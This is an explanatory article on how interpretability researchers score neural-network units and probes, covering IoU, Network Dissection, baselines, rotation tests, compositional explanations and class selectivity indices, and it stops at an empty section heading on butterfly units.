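# Measuring interpretability with selectivity, concept alignment and probe scores

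## What is scored, and what a score can claim

Interpretability research studies what information the components of a trained neural network carry and how they produce its output. Training sets the network's weights, and no one decides in advance what any single component will do. Researchers therefore look for components that match something a person would recognise, such as dogs in photographs or verbs in sentences, and commonly report the match as a number. These numbers measure different things, such as how much a component's activity overlaps with a concept, or how accurately a second, smaller model can read a property from the network's internal state.

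In "concept alignment", "alignment" means a match between a network's internals and human concepts, not the alignment of an AI system's goals. "Selectivity" refers to three different quantities. Class selectivity is how much more a component responds to one class of inputs than to the others. Probe selectivity is the probe's accuracy on a real task minus its accuracy on a task with random labels. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) uses "selectivity" for the damage that removing a component does to one task minus the largest damage it does to any other.

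### The parts of a network

A network processes its input in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them according to its weights, and passes a new list to the next layer. The numbers in these lists are called activations, and they change with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training. A unit is one component of a layer whose activation researchers record, such as a neuron or a convolutional filter. Convolutional filters are used in image networks, and each one checks for the same small pattern at every position in the image.

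A layer with *d* units yields *d* numbers for each input, which are the coordinates of a point in a *d*-dimensional activation space. Each unit is one axis of that space. A direction is a weighted mixture of units, and its activation is the weighted sum of their activations. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, use "unit" for anything that gives one number per input, including directions. Most scores for units also work for directions without changes.

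Some units respond to one recognisable thing, but many do not. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats and programming-language tokens. The field calls such units polysemantic. A score that compares a unit with one concept at a time will be low for them, even if the layer as a whole represents the concept well.

One explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not all perpendicular. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, illustrate it with five features in two dimensions, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. A feature's reading here is the dot product of the activation vector with that feature's direction. If one feature is active at strength 1, the reading is 1 for that feature, 0.31 for each of its two neighbours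 and −0.81 for each of the two far corners. The network can remove the negative readings by setting them to zero. The readings become misleading when two non-adjacent features are active together at strength 1, because each then has a reading of only 0.19, while the inactive feature between them has a reading of 0.62.

Superposition is useful only when features are sparse, meaning that few of them are active on any one input. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) states the condition as far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features. High-dimensional spaces also have much more room for features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Whether large language models work this way remains open. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, treat superposition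 as a hypothesis and point out that polysemantic units can also arise in networks with enough neurons for every feature.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) grew out of this hypothesis. An SAE is a two-layer network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Standard training penalises both reconstruction errors and the total activation of the dictionary entries. Each entry is called a latent. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers often prefer this word because "feature" already has several meanings.

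A probe is a small supervised model, often a linear classifier, that researchers train to predict a property from a network's activations. They collect activations for labelled inputs, fit the probe on some of them and measure its accuracy on the rest. Probing leaves the network unchanged. Ablation intervenes in it by setting a component's activation to zero or to an uninformative value such as its average. The experimenter then runs the rest of the network and records the change in the output.

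### One unit and 10,000 images

Suppose a test set has 10,000 images, 100 of which contain a dog, and a unit fires on 60 images, 40 of which contain a dog. (Here "fires" means that the unit's activation, which is a number, exceeds a threshold someone has chosen.) The images divide as follows:

| | Dog in the image | No dog | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit fires | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Unit silent | 60 | 9,880 | 9,940 |
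| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Five common scores come straight from these counts.

| Score | Definition | Value for the dog unit |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Of the images on which the unit fires, the share with the concept | 40 / 60 = 0.67 |
| Recall | Of the images with the concept, the share on which the unit fires | 40 / 100 = 0.40 |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | (2 × 40) / (60 + 100) = 0.50 |
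| Intersection over union (IoU) | Images with both firing and concept, divided by images with at least one of the two | 40 / 120 = 0.33 |
| False-positive rate | Of the images without the concept, the share on which the unit fires | 20 / 9,900 = 0.2% |

All five describe the same unit but leave very different impressions. A third of the unit's firings are wrong, even though its false-positive rate is only 0.2%. The rate is low because the number of false positives is divided by all 9,900 images without dogs.

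Precision has a related weakness, since it depends on how common the concept is in the test set. If the unit were tested on 5,000 dog images and 5,000 others, with the same recall and false-positive rate, it would fire on 2,000 dog images and about 10 others. Its precision would rise from 0.67 to 0.995 and its IoU from 0.33 to 0.40, although the unit itself had not changed. The scores also depend on the threshold. If a lower one made the unit fire on 300 of the original images, 80 of them with dogs, recall would double to 0.80, while precision would fall to 0.27 and IoU to 0.25.

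F1 and IoU both drop when a unit misses the concept and when it fires on other things. Each can be calculated from the other, because F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). They therefore rank units in the same order, although IoU is lower except at 0 and 1. Network Dissection, an early method for matching units in image networks to labelled concepts, scores units by IoU.

Oikarinen and colleagues use six pictures, of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, to show why a score should count both kinds of error. The unit fires on the three pets. It has perfect precision for the label "animal", since every picture it fires on shows an animal, and perfect recall for "dog", since it fires on both dogs. IoU is 0.5 for "animal" and 0.67 for "dog", and reaches 1 only for "pet". They use the names precision and recall the other way round, because they treat the concept as a prediction of the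 unit's firing, whereas the table above treats the firing as a detector of the concept. Anyone comparing figures across papers has to check which convention each paper uses.

### Why a score needs a baseline

Plain accuracy is the share of images on which the unit's firing agrees with the presence of a dog. The dog unit is right on 9,920 of 10,000 images, or 99.2%. A unit that never fires would be right on 99.0%, because only 1% of the images contain a dog. Without this comparison, a reader couldn't tell that nearly all of the dog unit's accuracy comes from the rarity of dogs.

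Researchers usually examine many units, which makes it more likely that one will score well by chance. A single unit that fired on 60 images at random would fire on 0.6 dogs on average, so 40 is far beyond chance. But among 1,000 such units, the best would typically fire on four dogs, giving it nearly seven times the average precision, and a paper that showed only that unit would seem to have found a weak dog detector. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a famous case of this error in neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The usual analysis, with no correction for the number of comparisons, found brain regions that appeared to respond.

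A statistical correction removes that kind of false alarm, but it does not help when the effect is real and comes from a different source than the researcher thinks. The remedy in that case is to repeat the whole scoring procedure on something that lacks the supposed mechanism.

One baseline is a random network, which has the same architecture but untrained weights. Some of the information in the input survives untrained layers, and a probe can often predict whether a word is a noun from the word's identity alone. Only the margin over the random network is therefore evidence of something that training added. Control tasks use random labels to test the probe itself. If a probe can learn arbitrary labels, the same capacity may account for part of its accuracy on the real ones. A random-feature baseline replaces the unit or latent with arbitrary directions in the same activation space. If those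 directions match the concept equally well, the chosen unit or latent has no special connection to it.

These baselines test different claims. Randomly rotating a layer's activation space usually lowers the scores of single units, because the axes now point in other directions. But a linear probe retrained on the rotated activations can do exactly as well as before, since rotation doesn't destroy any information. The rotation is therefore a strict test of claims about particular units, but it can't test claims about what a linear probe can decode.

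*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a formal test. Apply the method to *B* randomised networks, count the number *k* that score at least as high as the real one, and compute

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

If none of 20 randomised networks reaches the observed score, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. With 100 networks, p can be as low as about 0.01. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) treats such comparisons as a minimum requirement, under which an explanation fails if it still holds with randomised labels or weights.

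### Four claims

A score that beats its baseline is evidence for one particular claim, but it is easy to make a stronger claim than the score supports. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a typical mistake is to show that a linear probe can read a concept and then report that the network computes it.

A score may be offered as evidence for four different claims. Association means a component is statistically related to a concept. Availability means someone can read a property out of the activations. Use means the network relies on the component, or on the information in it, to produce its output. Recovery means the method has found the real component or circuit. A circuit is the subset of components and connections that carries out a given behaviour. The dog unit can illustrate how each claim may hold without the next.

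In the original figures, the unit's firing is clearly associated with dogs, which appear in 1% of all the images and in 67% of those on which it fires. But the unit does not fire on 60 of the 100 images with dogs, so nobody could reliably tell from it whether an image contains one. A probe may do better by combining many units, but its result would describe the layer as a whole rather than this unit.

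An improved unit might fire on all 100 dogs and on nothing else, so that anyone could tell from it without error whether a dog is present. But if the later layers give the unit a weight of zero, it has no effect on the output, and the network doesn't use the information. Barez and colleagues therefore accept probe accuracy as evidence that a network encodes a property, but not as evidence that the network uses it.

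Suppose instead that the weights are not zero, and that a second unit fires on exactly the same images. The network outputs "dog" if either unit fires. Forcing the first unit on when the input is a picture of a car makes the network output "dog", so the network uses that unit. But ablating it alone changes nothing, because the second unit still fires. A null result from ablation is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use a component.

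The twin also shows the difference between use and recovery. A method might name the first unit alone as the circuit for dogs. Researchers often check such a proposal for faithfulness by replacing everything outside the circuit and measuring how well the circuit reproduces the full network's output. The first unit alone reproduces every answer, so the proposal gets a perfect score even though it omits half of the mechanism. The twin alone would get the same score, as would both units together. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* analyzes this arrangement and proves that preferring the smallest circuit cannot resolve the ambiguity, because the two one-unit circuits are mirror images of each other. Further interventions can resolve it. If the first unit were the whole circuit, forcing the twin on would have no effect, but the experiment shows that it does.

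Quirke draws a finer distinction between three questions about what a network does with a component: whether the component matters for a behaviour, whether restoring its activation repairs the damage from an ablation, and whether moving that activation into another prompt also moves the computation. A result on one does not settle the others.

Recovery is the hardest of the four claims to establish, because nobody knows the correct answer for an ordinary trained network. A direct check needs ground truth, meaning features or circuits that the experimenter put there. Sharkey and colleagues describe getting it by setting a small network's weights by hand or by compiling a program into them. For other networks, they recommend treating any description of a component's role as a hypothesis until it has been shown to predict the network's behaviour well.

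## Concept alignment of single units

Concept alignment is the degree to which a unit is active exactly where a human-labelled concept is present. The standard measurement for image networks comes from *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017). A convolutional filter gives one activation for each position in the image, forming a grid called an activation map. *Network Dissection* treats this map as an outline of one kind of thing, such as dogs, and compares it with labels for the same pixels. This test is stricter than the one in the previous section, where the dog unit only had to fire on images containing a dog.

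### From activation map to label

The labels come from Broden, a dataset that Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing ones. It has more than 60,000 images and 1,197 concepts in six categories: scenes, objects, object parts, materials, textures and colours. Objects (584) and scenes (468) make up most of the list, and there are only 11 colours. Scene and texture labels apply to whole images, while the others usually apply to individual pixels. A pixel can have several labels, so one on the leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

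Network Dissection scores a unit in five steps:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's activation map.
2. Choose a threshold that the unit's activation exceeds at 0.5% of all map locations in the dataset.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled image by interpolating between neighbouring values. This step is necessary because late layers have coarse maps, such as 14 × 14 in the last convolutional layer of the network VGG-16.
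4. Mark every pixel at which the enlarged map reaches the threshold. These pixels form the unit's mask.
5. Compare the mask with each of the 1,197 concepts, as if the unit had the task of segmenting the images for that concept.

The comparison uses IoU, computed over the whole dataset:

IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

Here M_k(x) is the mask of unit k on image x, and L_c(x) is the set of pixels with label c. Both sums run over the images that have at least one label from the same category as c.

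Because IoU adds up pixels across all images before dividing, images with large objects have the most influence. If a unit covers 500 of the 1,000 dog pixels in one picture, none of the 100 in another, and nothing else, its IoU is 500/1,100, or 0.45, although it misses one of the two dogs completely. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, found that even the best unit for a concept had an IoU of zero on many images of it, often because no activation exceeded the threshold.

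Bau and colleagues label each unit with the concept that gives its highest IoU, and call the unit a detector if that IoU is above 0.04. A layer's score is its number of unique detectors, which is the number of different concepts its detectors are labeled with, so ten dog detectors count once. Of the architectures they tested, ResNet scored highest, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. However, the score depends partly on the layer's width. When they tripled the width of the last convolutional layer in a modified AlexNet, the number of unique detectors rose, while accuracy stayed within about half a percentage point of the original.

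### What the 0.04 cut-off means

An IoU of 0.04 is easy to reach when the concept and the unit's mask are about the same size. If both cover the same number of pixels and a fraction x of the mask lies inside the concept, the IoU is x / (2 − x), which equals 0.04 when x is about 7.7%. A unit can therefore pass the threshold even if more than 90% of its mask lies outside the concept.

For very common concepts, passing is impossible. Suppose the mask covers 0.5% of the pixels and lies entirely inside a concept that covers a larger fraction c. The intersection is then the whole mask and the union is the whole concept, so

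IoU = 0.005 / c.

A unit's mask covers 0.5% of the pixels, and the unit passes for a concept only if the intersection over union (IoU) of the mask and the concept is above 0.04. No unit can pass for a concept that covers 12.5% of the pixels or more, even if the unit fires only on that concept. Nor can a unit pass for a concept that covers less than 0.02% of the pixels, because the mask is then more than 25 times as large as the concept.

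These limits assume that the mask covers 0.5% of the pixels counted. Enlarging the map can change that share somewhat, and leaving out images can change it a lot. If only a quarter of the images had labels in the concept's category and the unit fired only on those, its mask would cover 2% of their pixels and the upper limit would rise to 50%. Leaving out images doesn't help with colours, because every pixel in Broden has a colour name. The eleven colours cover an average of 9.1% of the pixels each. The highest possible IoU for a colour of that size is 0.055, so even a perfect detector would barely pass, and it would fail if the colour were very common.

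The choice of 0.5% therefore affects which kinds of concepts can become a unit's label. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), the longer journal version, varied the threshold from 0.25% to 4%. With looser thresholds, more units received colours and textures as labels. Two units that matched paintings and horses at 0.5% both matched "brown" best at looser settings. Zhou and colleagues prefer the tight threshold because it brings out such differences between units. But the shift in labels is also partly due to arithmetic, since moving from 0.5% to 4% raises the highest possible IoU for an average colour from 0.055 to 0.44.

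The cut-off is well above the IoU expected by chance in a single comparison. A mask that covered 0.5% of the pixels at random would have an expected IoU of at most about 0.005, whatever the concept. Lucky matches are more likely in practice because the method keeps the best of 1,197 comparisons and because activations form blobs instead of scattered pixels. Bau and colleagues included an AlexNet with random weights as a baseline, and it ranked last. They also report that changing the IoU cut-off changes the number of detectors but leaves the order of the networks stable.

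### Comparing the labels with human descriptions

Bau and colleagues asked crowdworkers to judge labels for the units of an AlexNet trained to classify scenes. Some labels were short descriptions written by earlier raters, and the others came from Network Dissection. New raters saw 15 images with a unit's most active patches highlighted and voted on whether a label described most of those patches, without being told where the label came from. The percentages below cover only the units for which raters accepted the human description in a first round.

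| Layer | Units with an accepted human description | Human descriptions accepted again | Network Dissection labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The labels did best in conv5, the last convolutional layer, where object concepts are common. They did worst in conv1, which Bau and colleagues attribute to Broden's short list of colours and textures. Network Dissection was limited to that list, while people could write any phrase. Zhou and colleagues' breakdown by type fits this explanation. In conv5, raters accepted 75% of the labels for object units but only 39% of those for texture units. They accepted 96% of the human descriptions of the texture units.

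This check can't confirm that a unit is a good detector, because the raters saw only its strongest activations. If a unit fired on a few dogs and ignored all the others, "dog" would still describe every patch they saw. Oikarinen and colleagues show that a check of this kind measures only precision, as the previous section defined it. IoU, by contrast, is one of only five metrics out of 18 that passed both of their sanity checks. In one, they randomly deleted half of a concept's labels to see whether the score would drop.

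### The rotation experiment

Random directions are a natural baseline for claims about single units, and earlier work had found random combinations of units to be as interpretable as the units themselves. Bau and colleagues tested this finding by applying a random rotation to the 256 units of conv5 in the scene-trained AlexNet. Their argument has three premises:

1. The rotation preserves the layer's discriminative power, meaning its usefulness for classification.
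2. The rotation removes 80% of the unique detectors.
3. The number of unique detectors measures the layer's interpretability.

They conclude that interpretability is a separate quantity from discriminative power, and that it depends on the axes.

Rotating a layer's activations does not change their discriminative power. If Q is the rotation and g is the rest of the network, a new network that computes g(Qᵀr) from the rotated activations r gives exactly the same output as the original. Zhou and colleagues also checked that later layers can be trained on rotated activations. They froze an AlexNet up to the pooled output of conv5 and retrained the layers above from scratch, reaching 51.7% accuracy with rotation and 51.9% without.

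Partial rotations lowered the number of detectors gradually. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times, they found a significant drop in two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects, so the loss isn't the result of one unlucky rotation. But a fifth of the detectors remained in the original experiment, which means random directions also match some Broden concepts. A raw count of unique detectors therefore overstates how special the learned axes are.

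The count is harder to defend as a measure of interpretability, because it depends on a particular concept list and threshold. The list is the same before and after rotation, so its gaps would explain the drop only if the rotated axes matched far more of the concepts that Broden lacks than the original units did. That is possible, but there is no obvious reason to expect it. Zhou and colleagues found that some rotated axes look more interpretable than they are. For the concept "head", the best rotated axis had very consistent top images but a lower IoU over the whole dataset, which may be why studies based on top images had found no difference. The threshold's effect on the drop is less certain, because the experiments that varied the threshold used the original units. At a loose threshold, where many units match colours, the drop could be larger or smaller than 80%.

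The count is also based on only one axis at a time. Fong and Vedaldi learned a weighted combination of all the filters in a layer for each concept and compared it with the best single filter on held-out images. In an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled object photographs, the combination segmented the concept at least as well as the single filter for 91.6% of the concepts in conv1 and 75.7% in conv5. The exceptions mostly had few training examples or covered very small areas. In conv5, results were best with 8 filters for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours.

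These results are compatible with the rotation experiment, which compares single units with random directions, not the best ones. Fong and Vedaldi also found that filters with high individual IoU tended to get large weights in the combination, and this correlation was statistically significant for 82% of the concepts in conv5. Single units thus align with concepts better than random directions do, but combinations of units usually align better still.

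The difference matters when researchers use the count to compare networks. Bau and colleagues found few object detectors in self-supervised networks, which learn from tasks that need no human labels, such as adding colour to grey photographs. In Fong and Vedaldi's tests, combining filters improved the scores of such networks five- to sixfold, compared with two- to fourfold for networks trained on labels. A network with a low count may therefore spread its concepts over several units rather than lack them.

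So the experiment supports the narrower conclusion that individual learned axes in these layers match Broden concepts more often than random axes do. It also shows that classification accuracy does not determine the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues saw this without artificial rotation too, when adding batch normalization, which rescales activations during training, raised AlexNet's accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but significantly reduced its detectors. They suspect that batch normalization lets the network rotate its axes as it learns. Across networks, however, those with more object detectors tended to be more accurate on new tasks, so the two quantities are still related. On the project's website, Bau and colleagues call interpretable units "just a hint" that deep networks may not be completely opaque.

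### Combining concepts into formulas

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) joins concepts with AND, OR and NOT to describe polysemantic units better. It uses beam search, which scores single concepts, extends the best ones with another concept in every possible way, keeps the ten formulas with the highest IoU, and repeats the last two steps. The search examines only a small part of all possible formulas.

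In the last convolutional layer of a scene-trained ResNet-18, mean IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. One unit labeled "bullring" had an IoU of 0.05. A ten-concept formula for sports fields other than football fields raised its IoU to 0.17, which suggests that the original label was far too narrow.

Allowing longer formulas can never lower the best possible IoU, so a gain doesn't prove that the unit represents one coherent concept. Suppose a unit marks 60 pixels, 20 of them on dogs and 20 on cars, and that dogs and cars cover 50 pixels each without overlapping. Its IoU is 20/90, or 0.22, for "dog", and 40/120, or 0.33, for "dog OR car". The longer formula describes the unit better, but the unit still responds to a mix of things. Mu and Andreas therefore inspected 128 units by hand. They judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination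 and that 31% fired for at least some unrelated concepts. Some of the meaningful units had odd formulas because Broden lacked the right label, such as "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" for a unit that turned out to detect vertical rails.

A unit with a high IoU may not help the network get the right answer. Mu and Andreas compared each unit's IoU with the model's accuracy on the inputs that activate it. The correlation was positive (0.31) in the image network but negative (−0.60) in a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. In the language model, the units with the highest IoU tended to follow crude shortcuts. For example, one favoured the answer "contradiction" when the word "man" appeared in the first sentence but not in the second.

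Beam search can also miss the best formula. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, developed a search that is certain to find it among formulas of up to three concepts, given the usual restrictions on how concepts combine. It calculates the highest IoU that any extension of a formula could reach, and discards the formula if another is sure to score higher. On Broden, beam search returned a different formula from this search for 9% of the units in a ResNet, 23% in an AlexNet and 39% in a DenseNet. Where the formulas differed, the average gain in IoU was small, for example from 0.073 to 0.077 in the ResNet.

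Two formulas can have the same IoU but different meanings. For one unit, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which seems to describe a unit that ignores ball pits in dining rooms. The dataset has no examples of these, so it can't support that reading. The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which has the same IoU but doesn't exclude ball pits in dining rooms. More generally, IoU can't distinguish between formulas that differ only on cases missing from the dataset.

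### Scoring the weaker activations

All the scores so far leave out the 99.5% of locations below the threshold, although the rest of the network also receives those activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) divides each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges, from weakest to strongest, and searches for the three-concept formula that best matches each range.

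The weakest range had the highest average IoU, 0.27, compared with 0.09 for the strongest. But the formulas for the weakest range were often lists of colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey", and the same few recurred across many units. When La Rosa and colleagues ran the method on untrained networks, they got this kind of formula in every range, so they treat such formulas as the default result for random activations. By this standard, 93% of the weakest ranges in a trained ResNet-18 did not respond to any specific concept.

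A high IoU is easy to get by chance when both regions are large. Two unrelated masks that each cover 40% of the pixels have an expected IoU of about 0.25, far above the 0.04 cut-off. That cut-off only makes sense for the small masks of the original method, so scores from different activation ranges need separate baselines.

Units also appear less specialised when more of their activation range is considered. Mu and Andreas had found that 31% of units responded to unrelated concepts at their strongest activations. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units across all five ranges and put the figure at about 85%, though they caution that such judgements are subjective. Still, a label like "horse unit" that is based on the top 0.5% of a unit's activations may be accurate only for that range.

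### Replacing human outlines with segmentation models

Drawing outlines by hand is slow, and it limits researchers to the concepts someone has already labelled. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) updated Network Dissection by generating the masks with a segmentation model, which assigns a concept to each pixel. It used 1,825 concepts and raised the share of locations counted as active from 0.5% to 1%. This change alone raises the size of the largest concept that can pass from 12.5% to 25% of the pixels, under the same assumption as before. In the last convolutional layer of a scene-trained VGG-16, the 512 units matched 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours.

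One unit matched airplanes with an IoU of only 0.09. Bau and colleagues used its peak activation to separate airplane photographs from others in ImageNet, with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. A unit can evidently help to tell whether an airplane is present even if it outlines the airplane badly. Its false alarms also affect whether it counts as an airplane detector, and the signal-detection critique in the next section examines them.

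In the update, Bau and colleagues also tested whether the network uses its units, which IoU doesn't measure. They set units to zero and measured how well the network could still tell one type of scene from all the others. For ski resorts, removing the four most important units, which matched snow, mountains, houses and trees, lowered accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while accuracy over all 365 scene types fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. They chose the units by how much removing them lowered accuracy, not by IoU, so the experiment mainly shows that each class relies on few units. A separate comparison links importance to concept alignment, since units that were important to more classes tended to have higher IoU.

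More direct evidence comes from a network that generates pictures. Removing 20 units that matched trees from a generator of church scenes eliminated more than half of the tree pixels in its pictures and left other objects intact. In a generator, the units act before the picture exists, so they help produce the trees.

Ordinary segmentation models recognise only a fixed list of concepts. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, use newer models that accept any list of words. Their method doesn't need human-drawn outlines, but it still needs a mask for every concept. As *CoSy* (2024) points out, compositional explanations apply mainly to convolutional units, and matching the latents of sparse autoencoders to concepts usually requires other kinds of labels.

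La Rosa and Gilpin first tested the new masks on a dataset that also had human ones. The average IoU for the strongest activations was similar, 0.079 with the model's masks and 0.070 with the human ones, but the two sets of explanations shared only 56% of their concepts. Some differences were trivial, such as "CD player" and "video player" for what was probably the same object. Others arose because neither list had a word for the pattern the unit responded to. The source of the masks thus seems to affect the labels of individual units more than the average score for a layer.

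The choice of images can matter even more. La Rosa and Gilpin had no suitable human-annotated masks for a network trained to identify bird species, so they tried the older method on a dataset of everyday scenes. One of the best matches was "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, eight times the usual cut-off. The overlap was real in those images, but it did not help explain how the network recognises birds. The new method used bird photographs and a list of bird parts, colours and species. 100 participants rated its explanations 4.30 out of 5 for relevance to the task, compared with 1.51 for the older method's.

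The method also lets users revise the list after looking at a unit's images. One unit's explanation consisted of near-synonyms for "brand" and had an IoU of 0.093. After La Rosa and Gilpin added words for shops and shop windows, the new explanation included them and scored higher. They argue that users can't force a wrong label on a unit, because the search discards any concept that fits worse than the existing ones. But a concept can fit better by accident, and this becomes more likely as a user tries more words. Scoring the revised explanation on images the user hadn't seen would help rule that out.

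## Class selectivity indices and why they disagree

A class selectivity index needs only one label per image, usually the class the network has learned to predict, whereas Network Dissection compares a unit's activation map with labelled pixels. The same unit can get very different scores from different selectivity indices because some compare average activations, some use only the strongest activations, and others use the threshold that best separates the classes.

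### The formulas

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted an index from neuroscience that compares averages. They first compute the unit's mean activation for each class in the test set. For a convolutional filter, they average over the activation map before averaging over images. The index then compares the highest class mean, μ_max, with the mean for all the other classes, μ_rest:

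class selectivity index = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

The class selectivity index is 0 if all class means are equal and 1 if only one class activates the unit. It depends only on the ratio of the highest class mean to the mean across the other classes. A ratio of 2:1 gives 0.33, 3:1 gives 0.5 and 19:1 gives 0.9. Later papers often call the index CCMAS, for "class-conditional mean activity selectivity". *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders* (2024) still uses it.

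CCMAS is only guaranteed to fall between 0 and 1 if activations can't be negative. If μ_max is 10 and μ_rest is −1, CCMAS is 11/9, or 1.22. Gale, Blything and colleagues (2019), in *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units*, point out that real units can score above 1 for this reason.

Morcos and colleagues note that a unit with a little information about every class would get a low score, so they repeated their analyses with mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activation reveals about the class overall. The two measures can move in opposite directions. In their networks, batch normalization lowered CCMAS but raised mutual information.

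Neuroscientists use the same formula for the face selectivity index (FSI), except that they choose the category in advance:

FSI = (μ_faces − μ_other) / (μ_faces + μ_other)

Another measure from the study of perception, d′ ("d-prime"), divides the difference between the means by the spread of the activations:

d′ = (μ_in − μ_out) / ((σ_in + σ_out) / 2)

Here "in" refers to images of the category, "out" to all others, and σ is usually the standard deviation. *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation* (2023) uses this version to find units that prefer scenes, tools or faces.

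Precision depends only on the images that activate a unit most. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) showed crowdworkers each unit's top 60 images, cropped to the regions that activated the unit. The workers named a common theme and marked the images that did not match it. Precision was the share of images that fit the theme, and about 60% of the units in each layer scored above 75%.

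*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) replaced the workers' themes with ImageNet's class labels. Precision became the largest share of a unit's top 60 images from a single class. This can be much stricter, because ImageNet treats each breed of dog as a separate class. If a unit's top images were all dogs, spread evenly over ten breeds, its precision would be 1.0 for a worker who wrote "dog" but 0.1 by ImageNet's labels.

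*Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) also starts from the top images, but gives more weight to those with higher activations. Its index is 1 if a single class dominates and 0 if every image comes from a different class.

The strictest measure is localist selectivity. A unit is localist for a class if every image of that class activates it more than any other image does. Some researchers call such units "grandmother cells", after an imagined neuron that responds only to one's grandmother. Martin (2021), in *Selectivity in Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis, turns the definition into a score by measuring the gap between the two groups:

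localist score = lowest activation in the class − highest activation outside it

If the result is negative, the score is 0. Recall at perfect precision is less strict. It is the share of the class's images that activate the unit more than any image from another class does, so a localist unit scores 1.

Maximum informedness takes the whole range of activations into account. For every class and every possible threshold, it calculates

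informedness = recall − false-positive rate

and keeps the highest value. A unit that fires equally often on the class and on everything else has an informedness of 0, and one that separates them perfectly has an informedness of 1.

### Three units with contradictory scores

Suppose a test set has 100,000 images, 1,000 of which are labelled "cat", and consider three units:

- The patchy unit has an activation of 100 on 100 of the cats and 0 on the other 900. It reaches 50 on 990 of the other images and stays at 0 on the rest.
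- The broad unit has an activation of 10 on every cat and on 4,950 other images, and 0 on the rest.
- The raised unit is never silent. Its activation is 0.88 on half of the cats and 0.92 on the other half, compared with 0.78 on half of the other images and 0.82 on the rest.

| Score for "cat" | Patchy unit | Broad unit | Raised unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCMAS | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Precision in the top 60 | 1.00 | 0.17 (ties broken at random) | 1.00 |
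| Localist | No | No | Yes |
| Recall at perfect precision | 0.10 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Maximum informedness | 0.10 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| d′ | 0.54 | 8.7 | 5.0 |

The patchy and broad units have the same CCMAS because both have a mean of 10 for cats and 0.5 for everything else, even though the patchy unit misses nine cats in ten and the broad unit misses none. Precision doesn't reflect these misses either, since 60 strong responses are enough for a perfect score.

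The raised unit separates cats from everything else without error, but its means of 0.9 and 0.8 are too close together for a high CCMAS. Subtracting 0.78 from all its activations would raise its CCMAS from 0.06 to 0.71. The next layer could cancel out this change by adjusting a constant, so the change would not affect what the network can do with the unit.

Martin found an extreme version of the patchy unit in a network trained on handwritten digits. It responded to only one image in the test set. CCMAS and a version of precision that counts only active images both gave it a perfect score of 1.0, but its maximum informedness was below 0.01. Very quiet units are common. Of the 9,547 units in Martin's 78 small networks, a fifth were silent on more than 90% of the images. The localist score has the opposite problem, because it was 0 for 70% of the units and so does not distinguish between them.

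The choice of index can also change which whole networks appear more selective. In Martin's experiments, average CCMAS was higher for networks trained on digits (0.81) than for networks trained to identify iris flowers from their measurements (0.76). Maximum informedness reversed the order, with 0.68 for the digit networks and 0.96 for the iris networks. Martin considers maximum informedness the most reliable of the four measures in the thesis, although it gives the same score to every unit that separates a class perfectly, however small the gap in activation between that class and the others.

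### The butterfly units in AlexNet

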